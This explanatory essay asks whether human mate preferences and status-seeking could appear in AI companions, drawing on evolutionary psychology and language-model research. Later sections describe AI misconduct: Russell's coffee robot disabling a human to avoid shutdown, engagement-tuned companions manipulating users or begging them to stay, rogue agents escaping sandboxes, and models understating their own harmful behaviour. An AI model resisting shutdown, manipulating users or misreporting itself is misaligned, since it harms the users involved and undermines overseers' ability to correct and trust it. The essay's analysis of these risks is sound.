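# Whether Human Attraction and Status-Seeking Would Carry Over to AI Companions

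## Attraction, status and how AI companions are made

An AI companion is a conversational system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, an app released to the public in 2017, offers a "friend" for free and a "partner" or "spouse" to users who pay. Character.ai lets users build their own characters, and some people form similar relationships with general-purpose chatbots. Today's companions run on language models, programs that learn from a very large body of mostly human writing to predict how a text continues. Each reply is the model's continuation of the conversation so far.

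People disagree about whether an AI companion would share human tastes in partners. Suppose a plain-looking, unemployed man of forty is thinking of signing up for an AI girlfriend. One friend encourages him. She reasons that the AI never had ancestors, so a handsome face or a good salary can mean nothing to it, and only his conversation will count. Another friend doubts this. The AI learned conversation from people, who constantly talk about who is out of whose league, so he sees no reason why it wouldn't have picked up their snobbery too. Each friend is assuming something about what attraction and status-seeking are in humans, and about where a companion's habits come from.

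### Attraction and its two kinds of explanation

Evolutionary psychologists treat attraction as an evolved motive, a desire that natural selection favored because it helped ancestors reproduce. On their account, people drawn to certain traits left more surviving children, who inherited the inclination. Youth and good looks matter because they suggest that a partner can have children, and money and ambition matter because they suggest that a partner can help provide for them. A preference for certain traits in a sexual or long-term partner is called a mate preference.

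This evolutionary history explains why the taste exists, but not what happens in a person who has it. Biologists call the historical reason the ultimate cause and the mechanism in the individual the proximate cause. For example, ancestors who liked sweet things ate more ripe fruit and got more energy from it, but people today eat biscuits because they taste good, and the same people will drink diet cola, which contains no energy. Similarly, a couple who have decided against having children still notice each other's looks, because attraction does not require thinking about offspring. An AI system lacks this evolutionary history, but whether anything in it functions like the mechanism is a separate question.

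The usual account of why men and women should want somewhat different things goes back to the biologist Robert Trivers. In *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (1972), he defined parental investment as anything a parent invests in one offspring that raises its chance of surviving but leaves the parent less able to invest in others. This includes feeding and guarding the young, but not courtship or fights with rivals.

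Every offspring has one mother and one father, he argues, so the two sexes produce the same total number. If one sex invests much more effort in each offspring, each of its members can raise only a few, and the other sex depends on that scarce effort. Members of the sex that invests less can gain by mating with several partners in turn, so they compete for the chance. Those who invest more do better by being choosy, because they gain little from extra matings and lose a great deal from a bad one.

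Trivers built on experiments in which the geneticist A. J. Bateman put five male and five female fruit flies together and used inherited markers to identify each offspring's parents. About 21 per cent of the males left no surviving offspring, against 4 per cent of the females. The number of offspring rose almost in proportion to the number of matings for males, but hardly rose after the first mating for females. Trivers also looked for species in which the father provides most of the parental care, because the sexes' courtship roles should reverse there. In phalaropes, a family of wading birds, the male alone broods the eggs and tends the chicks, while the females are larger, brighter and more aggressive and do the courting. He conceded that nobody had yet measured how much each sex invests in such species, so this support for his theory was only suggestive.

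Humans are an in-between case. A woman's minimum investment in a child is a pregnancy and a man's is close to nothing, yet many fathers support their children for decades. Trivers expected the sexes to be about equally choosy when they invest similar amounts. His argument therefore gives reason to expect men and women to broadly agree on what they want in a partner, but to differ over the traits that matter most for fertility and resources.

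### What people want in a partner, and the quarrel over why

In *Sex differences in human mate preferences* (1989), the psychologist David Buss analysed answers from 10,047 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. He predicted that women would value earning capacity and ambition more than men would, and that men would place more value on youth, looks and chastity. Participants rated traits on a four-point scale from irrelevant to indispensable, and also ranked traits against one another. For 27 of the countries, Buss could compare the answers with the ages at which people actually married, which gave him some check on whether stated preferences matched behaviour.

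The main results largely matched his predictions. Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2020), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*, recount that women rated "good financial prospects" higher than men did in 36 of the 37 samples, and that men rated "good looks" higher than women did in 34. On average, women preferred husbands older than themselves, and men preferred younger wives. Both sexes ranked kindness and intelligence highest, a finding that popular retellings tend to omit.

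The sexes differ more clearly when their preferences are considered together than when each is considered alone. Daniel Conroy-Beam and colleagues analysed all the preferences in Buss's data together. According to UT Austin's *Genders Differ Dramatically in Evolved Mate Preferences* (2015), they could identify a respondent's sex from the full pattern with 92.2 per cent accuracy, far better than any single trait would allow. Preferences also vary with culture. Buss and others compared Chinese answers from 1983 with newer ones, and UT Austin's *Growing Economy Sparks Change in Chinese Mating Preferences, Research Shows* (2011) describes a marked fall in the value that both sexes placed on virginity. The age gap that men preferred grew from 2.15 to 3.41 years. Buss took the comparison as evidence of both cultural change and the persistence of sex differences over time.

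Eagly and Wood proposed a rival explanation of Buss's findings in 1999. They argued that men's greater upper-body strength and women's child-bearing made it efficient for men and women to do different work, and that men's roles brought more status. Societies then came to expect different behaviour from men and women, and people learned to meet those expectations. A woman who expects to earn little has good reason to look for a husband who earns well, even without an inborn preference for wealth. In *Biosocial Construction of Sex Differences and Similarities in Behavior*, Wood and Eagly contrast this account with evolutionary theories in which present-day circumstances merely trigger responses that selection shaped long ago.

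If their explanation is right, the differences should shrink where men and women are more equal. Eagly and Wood reanalysed Buss's data and found this pattern for the preferred age of a partner, and for earning capacity when people ranked it but not when they rated it. Gangestad, Haselton and Buss reanalysed the same data in 2006, controlling for latitude, region and income, and found no such link. Zentner and Mitura found one again in 2012, both in Buss's data and in a new online sample from ten countries. By then there were many analyses but very little new data, and hardly any two teams had used the same method.

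Walter and colleagues surveyed 14,399 people in person in 45 countries in 2016 and registered their analysis plan before looking at the results. Participants rated their ideal long-term partner on five traits, each from 1 to 7.

| Trait of the ideal partner | Women's average | Men's average | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 6.23 | 6.12 | 0.12, women higher |
| Health | 6.10 | 6.00 | 0.09, women higher |
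| Intelligence | 6.03 | 5.92 | 0.12, women higher |
| Physical attractiveness | 5.56 | 5.85 | 0.27, men higher |
| Good financial prospects | 5.48 | 5.11 | 0.30, women higher |

Buss's two sex differences, over looks and money, reappear but are modest. The gap over money is 0.30 standard deviations, which means a woman picked at random would ask for better finances than a man picked at random about 58 times in 100. The gaps also vary a good deal by country. The gap over looks was widest in Brazil and absent in China, where women's ratings were if anything slightly higher, while the gap over money was widest in China. A statistical model using these five traits could correctly guess a participant's sex 63 per cent of the time. This is well below the 92 per cent in Conroy-Beam's earlier analysis, which must be at least partly because that analysis used eighteen traits.

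The sex differences are real, but a survey of this kind cannot settle what causes them. Couples were closer in age in more equal countries, as Eagly and Wood would expect, but equality did not reliably predict the sex differences in stated preferences. Only one index of equality showed a link, and only with financial prospects. FORRT's *The origins of sex differences in human behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also records that Zhang and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce the link with equality in 2019. The evolutionary prediction that people value looks more where infectious disease is common failed as well. Walter and colleagues reasonably caution that a national index may be a poor guide to participants' own circumstances.

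If Eagly and Wood are even partly right, people get some of their taste in partners from the expectations around them, so the fact that a machine never evolved is a weaker reason to think it could not have the same taste. A companion that had absorbed human preferences exactly as people state them would put kindness first and looks and money last. But most of these figures come from questionnaires about an ideal partner, and people may well choose differently when an actual person is in front of them.

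### Dominance, prestige and display

Status is a position in a group that brings deference from its other members. People reach it in two ways. One is dominance, which Zeng, Cheng and Henrich's *Dominance in Humans* defines as the side of hierarchy that comes from aggression, threats and intimidation. Colleagues give way to an office bully, for example, because crossing him is unpleasant, and they would be glad to see him leave.

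The best surgeon in a hospital has prestige. Nobody is afraid of her, but junior doctors seek her out, laugh at her jokes and take on her dull paperwork. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) explains such behaviour by the way humans learn. People get most of their skills from others, so natural selection favoured learners who could pick out the most successful person around and copy that person. Copying works better at close range and over a long time, so learners offer deference in exchange for access. In this theory, humans evolved a readiness to flatter the person they copy in order to gain that access.

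The exchange needs no threats because it benefits both parties. Cheng writes in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* that prestigious people may offer useful knowledge, help in getting a group to cooperate, and contributions to common projects in return. Researchers still use the distinction between dominance and prestige. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) applied it to social networks in rural Colombia in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*.

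"Caring about status" can thus mean wanting rank for oneself, deferring to people who have it, or wanting a partner who has it, which is as much a matter of attraction as of status. These tendencies can occur separately, in machines as well as in people. An AI companion could constantly flatter its user without seeking rank itself, so evidence that it does one of these things is not evidence that it does the others.

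People also advertise their status. A watch that costs a year's rent tells the time no better than a cheap one, but it suggests to other people that the wearer is wealthy. Economists and biologists call this signalling, and the signal is believable only because someone without the money could not easily have bought the watch.

### Four stages that shape a companion

Developers or operators can change how an AI companion behaves at four points in its making. The example below follows one message, in which a user writes that he has lost his job, through all four.

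In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any kind of text. When someone in a human-written text loses a job, other people may offer sympathy or the name of a recruiter, or they may sneer, and sometimes a girlfriend leaves. A pretrained model can produce any of these responses, with probabilities that depend on the preceding text, and nobody has yet chosen which ones it should favor.

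Developers begin to select a model's character during post-training. They train the model further on examples of good replies, or have people (sometimes other models) compare replies and then reward the kind they prefer. If raters prefer sympathy to sneering, the model becomes more likely to respond with sympathy, even in conversations unlike any the raters saw. The result is a fairly stable persona, a character the model has learned to simulate. According to one hypothesis, the persona selection model, post-training selects this character from the many the model learned in pretraining.

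The operator of a companion product then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It typically describes the companion's name, age, temperament and way of treating the user. The prompt doesn't change the model's internal numbers, and the operator can rewrite it in an afternoon. Many operators rent a finished model from another company, so writing the prompt is their main work. If the prompt describes a woman who adores ambitious men, that description may lead the model to reply coolly to an unemployed user.

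*From Preference to Reciprocity* (Fan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a prompt can shape the preferences a language model expresses. The researchers simulated a Chinese marriage market in which language models played the men and women. Every character had an age, income, education, family background, housing situation and level of physical attractiveness. The researchers gave male and female characters different private instructions about what to value, based on Zhou and colleagues' published statistical results on mate choice in China. They also had the models reason through the traits step by step before scoring each candidate. The male characters' overall scores were then most closely associated with appearance, and the female characters' with housing, income and education. A simpler baseline without the step-by-step reasoning did not reproduce this pattern.

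Fan and colleagues checked the models' rankings against a formula they had derived from the same results by Zhou and colleagues, so good agreement shows that the models followed their instructions well, not that they would favour a homeowner without being asked. Anyone who wants to know whether a companion's model favours wealthy people therefore has to look at the prompt before the replies.

The last stage begins once the product has customers. The operator can record which replies users rate highly, how long they stay and whether they come back the next day. It can train the model further on those records, or run several versions side by side and keep whichever does best. The technique may be the same as in post-training, but customers' behaviour now determines what counts as success, and a long session counts whatever the reason for it. If users who have just lost their jobs stay ten minutes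 longer when the companion begs them not to log off, tuning on time spent will make begging more common, even if nobody at the company asked for it or knows about it. An outsider with only the transcript would find it hard to tell whether the begging came from this tuning, a line in the character description, or the novels in the pretraining text.

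## What it would mean for a human motive to carry over

Suppose the unemployed man signs up, and his AI girlfriend becomes colder when he mentions that he has no job. One friend will say that it has picked up human snobbery, and the other that the model is only continuing a familiar kind of scene. They disagree only about what caused the replies. "Carrying over" could mean at least five things, and the table applies each to the human preference for a wealthy partner.

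| Meaning | Applied to wealth | Observation in favour | Observation against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model can tell that people prefer wealthy partners | It predicts which dating profiles people will pick | Its predictions do no better than guessing |
| Bias | Wealth tilts its judgement of other things | Raising the salary in a profile, and nothing else, raises its rating of the man's sense of humour | The rating stays the same |
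| Role-play | It favours the wealthy when a role calls for that | Playing a gold-digger, it warms to a rich suitor | It treats rich and poor suitors alike even in that role |
| Functional motive | Wealth steers its choices across roles and situations | It gives rich users more attention under many different character descriptions, even at some cost to its task | The favouritism disappears with a new character description |
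| Felt desire | It feels some attraction to wealth | No agreed test | No agreed test |

Each of the first four can be true without the one below it.

### From knowledge to felt desire

A language model could hardly predict human writing without representing what people want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes a short story, partly written by an Anthropic language model, in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing this requires some representation of what David wants, but that is no reason to conclude that the model wants the job.

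A model can predict that people will favour the rich without favouring the rich itself. In practice, it can be hard to tell such predictions from bias. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) reports that models and people agreed strongly about which written profiles were socially attractive. But a model that gives a profile a high score may be predicting what people would say or giving its own judgement, and the score doesn't show which. A better test of bias is to ask the model about something to which the trait is irrelevant. For example, if two loan applicants have identical finances and the model rates the one who looks better in their photograph as more trustworthy, appearance has influenced its judgement.

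That biased model might not show the preference in role-play. It may refuse to play a girlfriend, or convincingly play one who doesn't care about looks. A model can also act out a preference without being biased itself. For example, Fan and colleagues simulated a marriage market in which the female characters had instructions to give homeowners a large bonus.

A functional motive would have to persist when the model changes character, because a preference that belongs only to a role ends with that role. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing chatbots as playing characters, so that people can use everyday psychological words without crediting the model with human traits it lacks. We can then say that a girlfriend character wants a rich man and leave open whether the model wants anything.

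Even a functional motive need not come with any feeling. Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has desires if ascribing desires to it explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that, on this view, some language model behaviour is evidence that the models have desires. Someone could accept that argument and still doubt that those desires feel like anything. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which describes "functional emotions" that influence a model's behaviour but don't imply that it experiences them.

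### Why a preference is not yet a motive

A bias affects a judgement the system is already making, whereas a motive leads the system to act to get what it favours, and to try another way if the first one fails. People easily confuse the two because both show up as favouring one thing over another. A model may rate handsome faces as more honest without seeking anyone's company, just as a juror may trust a good-looking witness without wanting to spend time with him.

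Even a consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't amount to a motive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving people of a particular nationality. The rankings they inferred from these choices predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices, so the models clearly had preferences in the sense of a stable ordering.

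The researchers then tested whether the models would work harder for what they preferred. They gave each model writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions, one promising an outcome the model ranked high and the other an outcome it ranked low. A panel of other models compared the two entries without knowing what either prompt had promised. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the model to do well, the entry written under that instruction won 76.8 per cent of the time, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement.

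A companion that reliably picks the richer of two men in a forced choice has therefore not shown that it would make any effort to get him. But the result doesn't show that language models lack motives. The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, and what they wrote then beat a version written with no stated outcome only 40.5 per cent of the time. Their developers had probably trained them not to help with such causes, and this training apparently affected how well they wrote. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the newest frontier models because of cost, and none of their outcomes involved a partner.

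A functional motive must also hold across roles. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for what different characters might share inside Google's Gemma-3-27B. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks, scored each task from its choices, and found a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted the scores. They then added this direction to the model's processing of one task and subtracted it from the other. Varying the strength and sign of this change moved the chance that the model picked the first task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

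The same direction controlled the choices of six other characters, including an evil one whose preferences were somewhat opposed to the default assistant's. The characters apparently shared some of the mechanism that produces preferences, but not the preferences themselves. A companion's preference for rich men could therefore depend on that shared mechanism and still disappear when its character description is removed. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a common set of preferences underlying all the characters, and their steering did not work the same way on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

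However, a preference that post-training gives to one character can sometimes show up when the model writes someone else's words. Marks and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message written as the user. In it, the user promised to give the assistant a dice problem if a coin landed heads, and to ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model had to continue the message, and it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many variants of the test, the version of the model with only pretraining typically gave the two outcomes about even odds, so the preference for heads seems to come from post-training. It might belong to the model as a whole, or the assistant's traits might affect other text the model writes.

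### Jealous lovers and attractive users

A novelist who writes a convincing jealous lover understands jealousy well and can portray it, but her readers can't tell from this whether she is jealous herself. If the hero of her next book is placid, the jealousy belonged to the first character.

If a chatbot whose system prompt describes a jealous girlfriend complains about the user's evening with a colleague, the obvious check is to delete that description and see whether the complaints stop. Even if the prompt caused them, the complaints may upset the user, and the operator who wrote the description is responsible for that.

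A chatbot that turns jealous without any such instruction is harder to classify. The model may have inferred the role of a jealous girlfriend, since the user calls it his girlfriend and girlfriends in fiction are often jealous of colleagues. Tuning on session length may also have favoured jealous replies because they kept users arguing. Marks and colleagues describe how a system could pursue users' attention even when none of its characters has that goal. A model trained for engagement might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's interest.

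A researcher could test whether the jealousy is more than an inferred role by having the same model play a tutor or a sister and checking whether it still tries to keep the user away from other people. If it does so in every role, and changes tactics when the user objects, it has a functional motive, whichever part of its training produced it.

Sometimes the role is little more than a name. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answer as "Peter", who picked the more attractive of two women but switched to the richer one when the prompt added a list of his peers' choices. This is good evidence of role-play but very weak evidence of a motive such as a taste for money, because the model was answering for somebody else and a few added lines reversed its answer.

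A companion in a group chat might keep drawing the conversation back to the members whose photographs it rates as most attractive. This is more than a biased rating, because looks affect whom the companion pursues. The explanation might instead be that attractive members write friendlier messages, so a researcher would first swap the photographs and keep the messages the same. She would then change the companion's character and instruct it to give everyone equal time. If it still found ways to favour the members with attractive photographs, that would be strong evidence of a functional motive. If earlier tuning had rewarded attention to attractive users, that would explain where the motive came from but wouldn't show that it was absent.

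### Why the companion's own word settles little

The man could ask his companion whether it minds that he is out of work, but neither answer would tell him much. Language models have claimed to be in love, and the text they learn from is full of such declarations, so a yes might only be imitation. A denial is no more reliable, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings. Marks and colleagues warn that such training may lead the model to represent the assistant as a character who has feelings and lies about them.

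Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They measured how often models did things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, and asked each model to estimate its own rates in different situations. The correlation between estimates and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, and was 0.28 when they saw the same questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general". The models seemed to draw on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Newer frontier models did not describe themselves more accurately. Models also understated harmful behaviour more when asked about themselves. If companions share this tendency, a companion that favours rich users will probably deny it.

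Models sometimes report their motivation accurately. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models that reported more motivation for one task than another were more likely to choose it in a separate session. Some of this agreement could come from a general idea of what AI assistants like doing, but the result still means that a model's statements about its wants have some value as evidence.

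Self-reports can also lag well behind choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose products on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with hidden priorities such as a strong dislike of noisy washing machines. Partway through training, the model's choices matched those priorities well, with a correlation of 0.82. But its descriptions of the priorities correlated with its choices at only 0.25, so anyone who relied on them would have badly misjudged how it chose. Later in training, the correlation between descriptions and choices rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything.

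Even an accurate report may not come from the process it describes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that this kind of training could also store a fact about the preferences, which the model then recites. Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked inside their models and found that choosing and reporting relied on more similar internal components in the models that reported accurately than in those that didn't. This check is promising, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users don't have.

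*Don't Ask* (2026) finds that requesting a numerical self-rating disturbs the internal state it is meant to measure, so "How much do you love me, out of ten?" is a poor question to ask an AI companion. People can also misreport their own preferences. Johansson and colleagues studied choice blindness, in which people fail to notice when an experimenter tells them they chose something other than what they did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that participants could be highly confident in their incorrect reports. But people's bodies and shared biology give others reasons beyond those reports to believe that they feel desire.

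It therefore remains unclear whether a companion could feel desire. The answer matters to a user who hopes that something really wants him and to anyone concerned about the welfare of AI systems. But the unemployed man gets the same cool reply whether or not anything feels disdain, so most of the practical dispute is about bias, role-play and functional motives. If the coolness comes from a role, a new character description should fix it. A bias could persist under the new description and also affect the companion's advice to him about money or work. A functional motive would be even harder to remove, because a companion barred from sneering at him could find other ways to give richer users more attention.

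## The argument that a mind that never evolved lacks these motives

The friend who encouraged the man to sign up reasoned that an AI with no ancestors could not care about his face or his salary. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar argument about power in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay. They were responding to the fear that intelligent machines would try to rule people, and did not discuss romance. Their argument, extended to attraction and status, runs as follows.

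1. Humans want attractive partners and high standing because those wants helped their ancestors to reproduce.
2. An AI system has no such ancestors.
3. A motive of this kind arises only from a history of natural selection, or because a designer puts it there.
4. So an AI system will lack these motives unless someone builds them in.

The first premise is open to dispute, since Eagly and Wood trace human partner preferences partly to social roles. The second is true in the sense that language models have no biological ancestors. The argument depends mostly on the third, because if a machine can acquire these motives in some other way, its lack of ancestors proves very little.

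### Elephants, orangutans and designed drives

Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence, like horns or claws, is a tool that helps an animal get what it wants but does not determine what it wants. Those wants come from instincts that evolved through natural selection. In their view, people associate intelligence with dominance only because clever primates used their intelligence to become dominant. An AI system never had to survive, so they expect its intelligence to serve whatever goals people set for it.

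Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other animals. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over them. They conclude that dominance-seeking is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence.

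These cases are decent evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make an animal domineering. They are poor evidence that only evolution can do so, because every animal in the comparison evolved. A gardener who has grown tomatoes in sand, clay and peat knows a lot about soils, but she still can't say whether tomatoes need soil at all. (They don't. Growers raise them in water.)

LeCun wants machines to have some drives. In his slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), he describes the behaviour of humans and animals as driven by objectives, and calls for assistants that can reason and plan yet remain "steerable and safe". In a reply to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reposted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a writer who appears to be LeCun says that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that designers should build AI so that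 it can pursue only the goals people give it, within guardrails.

In The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, LeCun points out that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that the urge to dominate varies from person to person. His model for such a machine is a smart colleague who has no wish to be in charge. If he is right, the designers of an AI girlfriend decide whether it cares about a man's salary.

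### Byrnes's case for innate circuitry

Zador and LeCun mostly assume that such motives need a special source. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, argues for this in *Two subsystems*, part of a series on AI that would learn the way a brain does. He divides the brain into two parts. The first, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, starts life producing useless output and learns from experience. The rest, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify and steers the learning part, mainly by sending it reward signals.

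Byrnes argues that a human cortex and a squirrel cortex learn in roughly similar ways but learn different things because different events trigger the reward. In an example he admits is oversimplified, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. In machine learning, too, the same learning program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on what its programmers reward.

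Byrnes argues that the learning part of the brain could not find these rewards by itself, because the genes do not determine in advance which neurons will store a learned pattern. A mouse, for example, benefits from running when a dark shape expands overhead, since the shape is often a hunting bird. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise such shapes, but the genes have no way to connect the neurons that store the pattern to running. Instead, they build a second, cruder detector in the brainstem and connect that one. Byrnes also lists the looks of potential mates, heights and snakes as inborn cues. If he is right, an AI system would share the human response to a pretty face only if somebody gave it a comparable detector and attached a reward.

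Byrnes counts status, jealousy, love, guilt and sympathy among the social instincts, and thinks a machine could be intelligent without any of them. People he calls high-functioning sociopaths understand the world, speak fluently and carry out elaborate plans, though their social instincts differ greatly from most people's. He also cites a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and hardly any negative social emotions but is still generally intelligent. A developer who cared only about capability could therefore leave the social instincts out, and Byrnes expects developers to do so. To put them in, someone would have to work out how they operate in humans and decide to copy them.

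Status needs more argument than faces do, because people could learn that being well thought of brings rewards. *Valence and social status* calls this possibility "convergent learning", in which people with similar brains and similar experiences all pick up the same habit. Byrnes rejects this explanation for status because status-seeking starts early in life and appears reliably, people differ in how much they care about it, and most can't stop caring even when nothing else depends on it. He also notes that sociopaths readily ask for pity, which gets them favours but sacrifices dignity, and he takes this as an example of social behaviour based purely on learned strategy.

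Byrnes withdrew that post in 2024 and now explains the same behaviour differently. In *Social drives 2*, he proposes an innate "Approval Reward", a pleasure in sensing that friends or idols feel good about oneself, and a displeasure when they don't. He thinks it leads people to want prestige, seek credit, avoid blame and follow fashion. Imagining the approval gives a faint version of the pleasure, and he guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he traces dominance-seeking mainly to a different drive. If he is right, a designer who wanted to reproduce human status-seeking would have to copy at least two mechanisms.

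The neuroscience behind this argument is still tentative. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis, though its author had proposed a related theory in 2016. The hardest problem is explaining how an inborn circuit could recognise an insult when the brain has to learn what insults are. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), but he calls it a sketch and admits that nobody has yet identified the neurons that would mark a person as friend or enemy. A reader of *Valence and social status* objected that children depend on adults from birth, so they could learn very early that other people's opinions matter. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the related claim that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for social rules, and favours cultural evolution as the explanation. If she is right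 about rules, learning could also account for some of the concern with approval.

Byrnes's case seems stronger for looks than for status. A child who is well liked gets food, help and company, so a general learning process could teach her to seek status. She gets almost nothing from looking at a symmetrical face, though she may later learn from magazines which faces to admire.

Byrnes lists love and sympathy beside jealousy and status, and expects all of them to be missing by default. An AI girlfriend without the instincts behind snobbery would presumably also lack those behind affection, so she wouldn't look down on the man for being out of work, but she wouldn't be fond of him either. The man's friend wouldn't like that second conclusion. LeCun finds machines without human instincts reassuring, while Byrnes finds them alarming because they would lack love and sympathy too. In *LeCun’s “A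 Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes replies that nobody yet knows how to write the built-in drives that would make LeCun's proposed machines kind and controllable.

### The coffee robot

LeCun shared the 2019 essay on Facebook, and a reader later preserved the discussion that followed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In reply to LeCun, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a robot in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chances of every outcome and the rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, so its best course is to press a button that switches off the human.

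Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the robot off first. Leaving the human alone is worth 1 − *p* on average. Pressing the button is worth 1, which is better whenever *p* is above zero. The robot protects itself because it can't fetch coffee once it is off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish for power. Staying on has become an instrumental goal, something a system pursues because it helps to reach other goals.

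Suppose pressing the button lowers the robot's reward by *c*. Pressing is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot will press only if *p* is greater than *c*. Much of LeCun and Zador's reply amounts to claiming that *c* would be large. LeCun thought that only a very stupid designer would omit a safeguard from the robot's objective, and that designers could add further terms as problems came up. Zador pointed out that attacking people would be a bad plan for a robot because they would retaliate. Russell answered that changing the problem naturally changes the solution. His point was that an ordinary goal can lead to dangerous behaviour even in a robot without the dangerous emotions.

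Whether safeguards would work is a separate question. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many caveats for designers to write them all into an objective. For example, a robot that loses points for pressing the button may still lock the kitchen door. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a forcefield instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

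Bengio said the disagreement was about whether people can give machines the right objectives. He thought it reasonable to hope so but far from certain, and suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with odds of 99.9 per cent while Russell would not. LeCun cited Facebook as an example of people correcting a bad objective, because it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought the same history supported his side, because a system with billions of users had run on the wrong objective until somebody changed it. He also warned that a system that learns from a fixed reward while dealing with people will learn to manipulate them, a warning more relevant to AI companions than the coffee robot example is.

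LeCun also objected in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained it in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. This objection has aged badly. By October 2026, journalists were asking him about AI agents that had gone rogue. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run such agents. That may explain how the agents got out, but it also implies that they needed to be contained.

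The coffee robot example refutes the premise that only evolution or a designer can supply a motive, at least if "motive" means a functional one, because a goal and some foresight are enough to produce one. But the robot acquires only motives that help it fetch coffee, and this restriction matters a good deal for attraction.

### Why reputation is useful and a symmetrical face is not

Suppose an operator assigns a companion to help a user stop smoking, and the companion can plan several conversations ahead. It can only give advice, and he follows advice from people he respects, so anything that raises his respect for the companion raises the chance that he quits. If the companion chooses its replies by their expected effect on his smoking, it will sometimes choose a reply because it raises that respect. It may remind him of the time its advice worked, play down a mistake, or cast doubt on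 a brother-in-law who recommends vaping. The companion has then begun to seek something like prestige even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

A companion built for almost any job, whether teaching Spanish, planning a group holiday or selling subscriptions, will also do better if people listen to it. Researchers call this pattern, in which many different goals lead to the same instrumental goal, instrumental convergence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects the idea as a forecast about AI but describes it fairly in an essay for Human Progress, crediting it to Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro. His examples are staying switched on, acquiring resources, improving one's abilities and resisting changes to one's goals. Influence and a good reputation count as resources, since people who trust a system will use their own abilities to help it.

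A taste for symmetrical faces is different, because foresight alone gives a machine no reason to have one. The taste is useless for nearly every job a companion could have. Good-looking users don't quit smoking more easily or learn Spanish faster, for example. A casting assistant is an exception, since it needs to judge faces. A system trying to spread a message might also recruit good-looking people because others listen to them, but it would choose them for the audience they reach and replace them if plain recruits proved more persuasive.

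The preference for a rich partner falls between the two. Money helps with almost any goal, so a system that could get users to spend money on its behalf would have a reason to cultivate wealthy ones. A reader of *Valence and social status* suggested a similar division in humans, in which women might learn to seek out powerful men because they are useful, while a separate sexual response draws them to healthy-looking men. Byrnes did not accept this as an explanation of the human case. The division does seem right for a machine, though, and it implies that an AI companion would have more reason to reject the unemployed man for his lack of money than for his looks.

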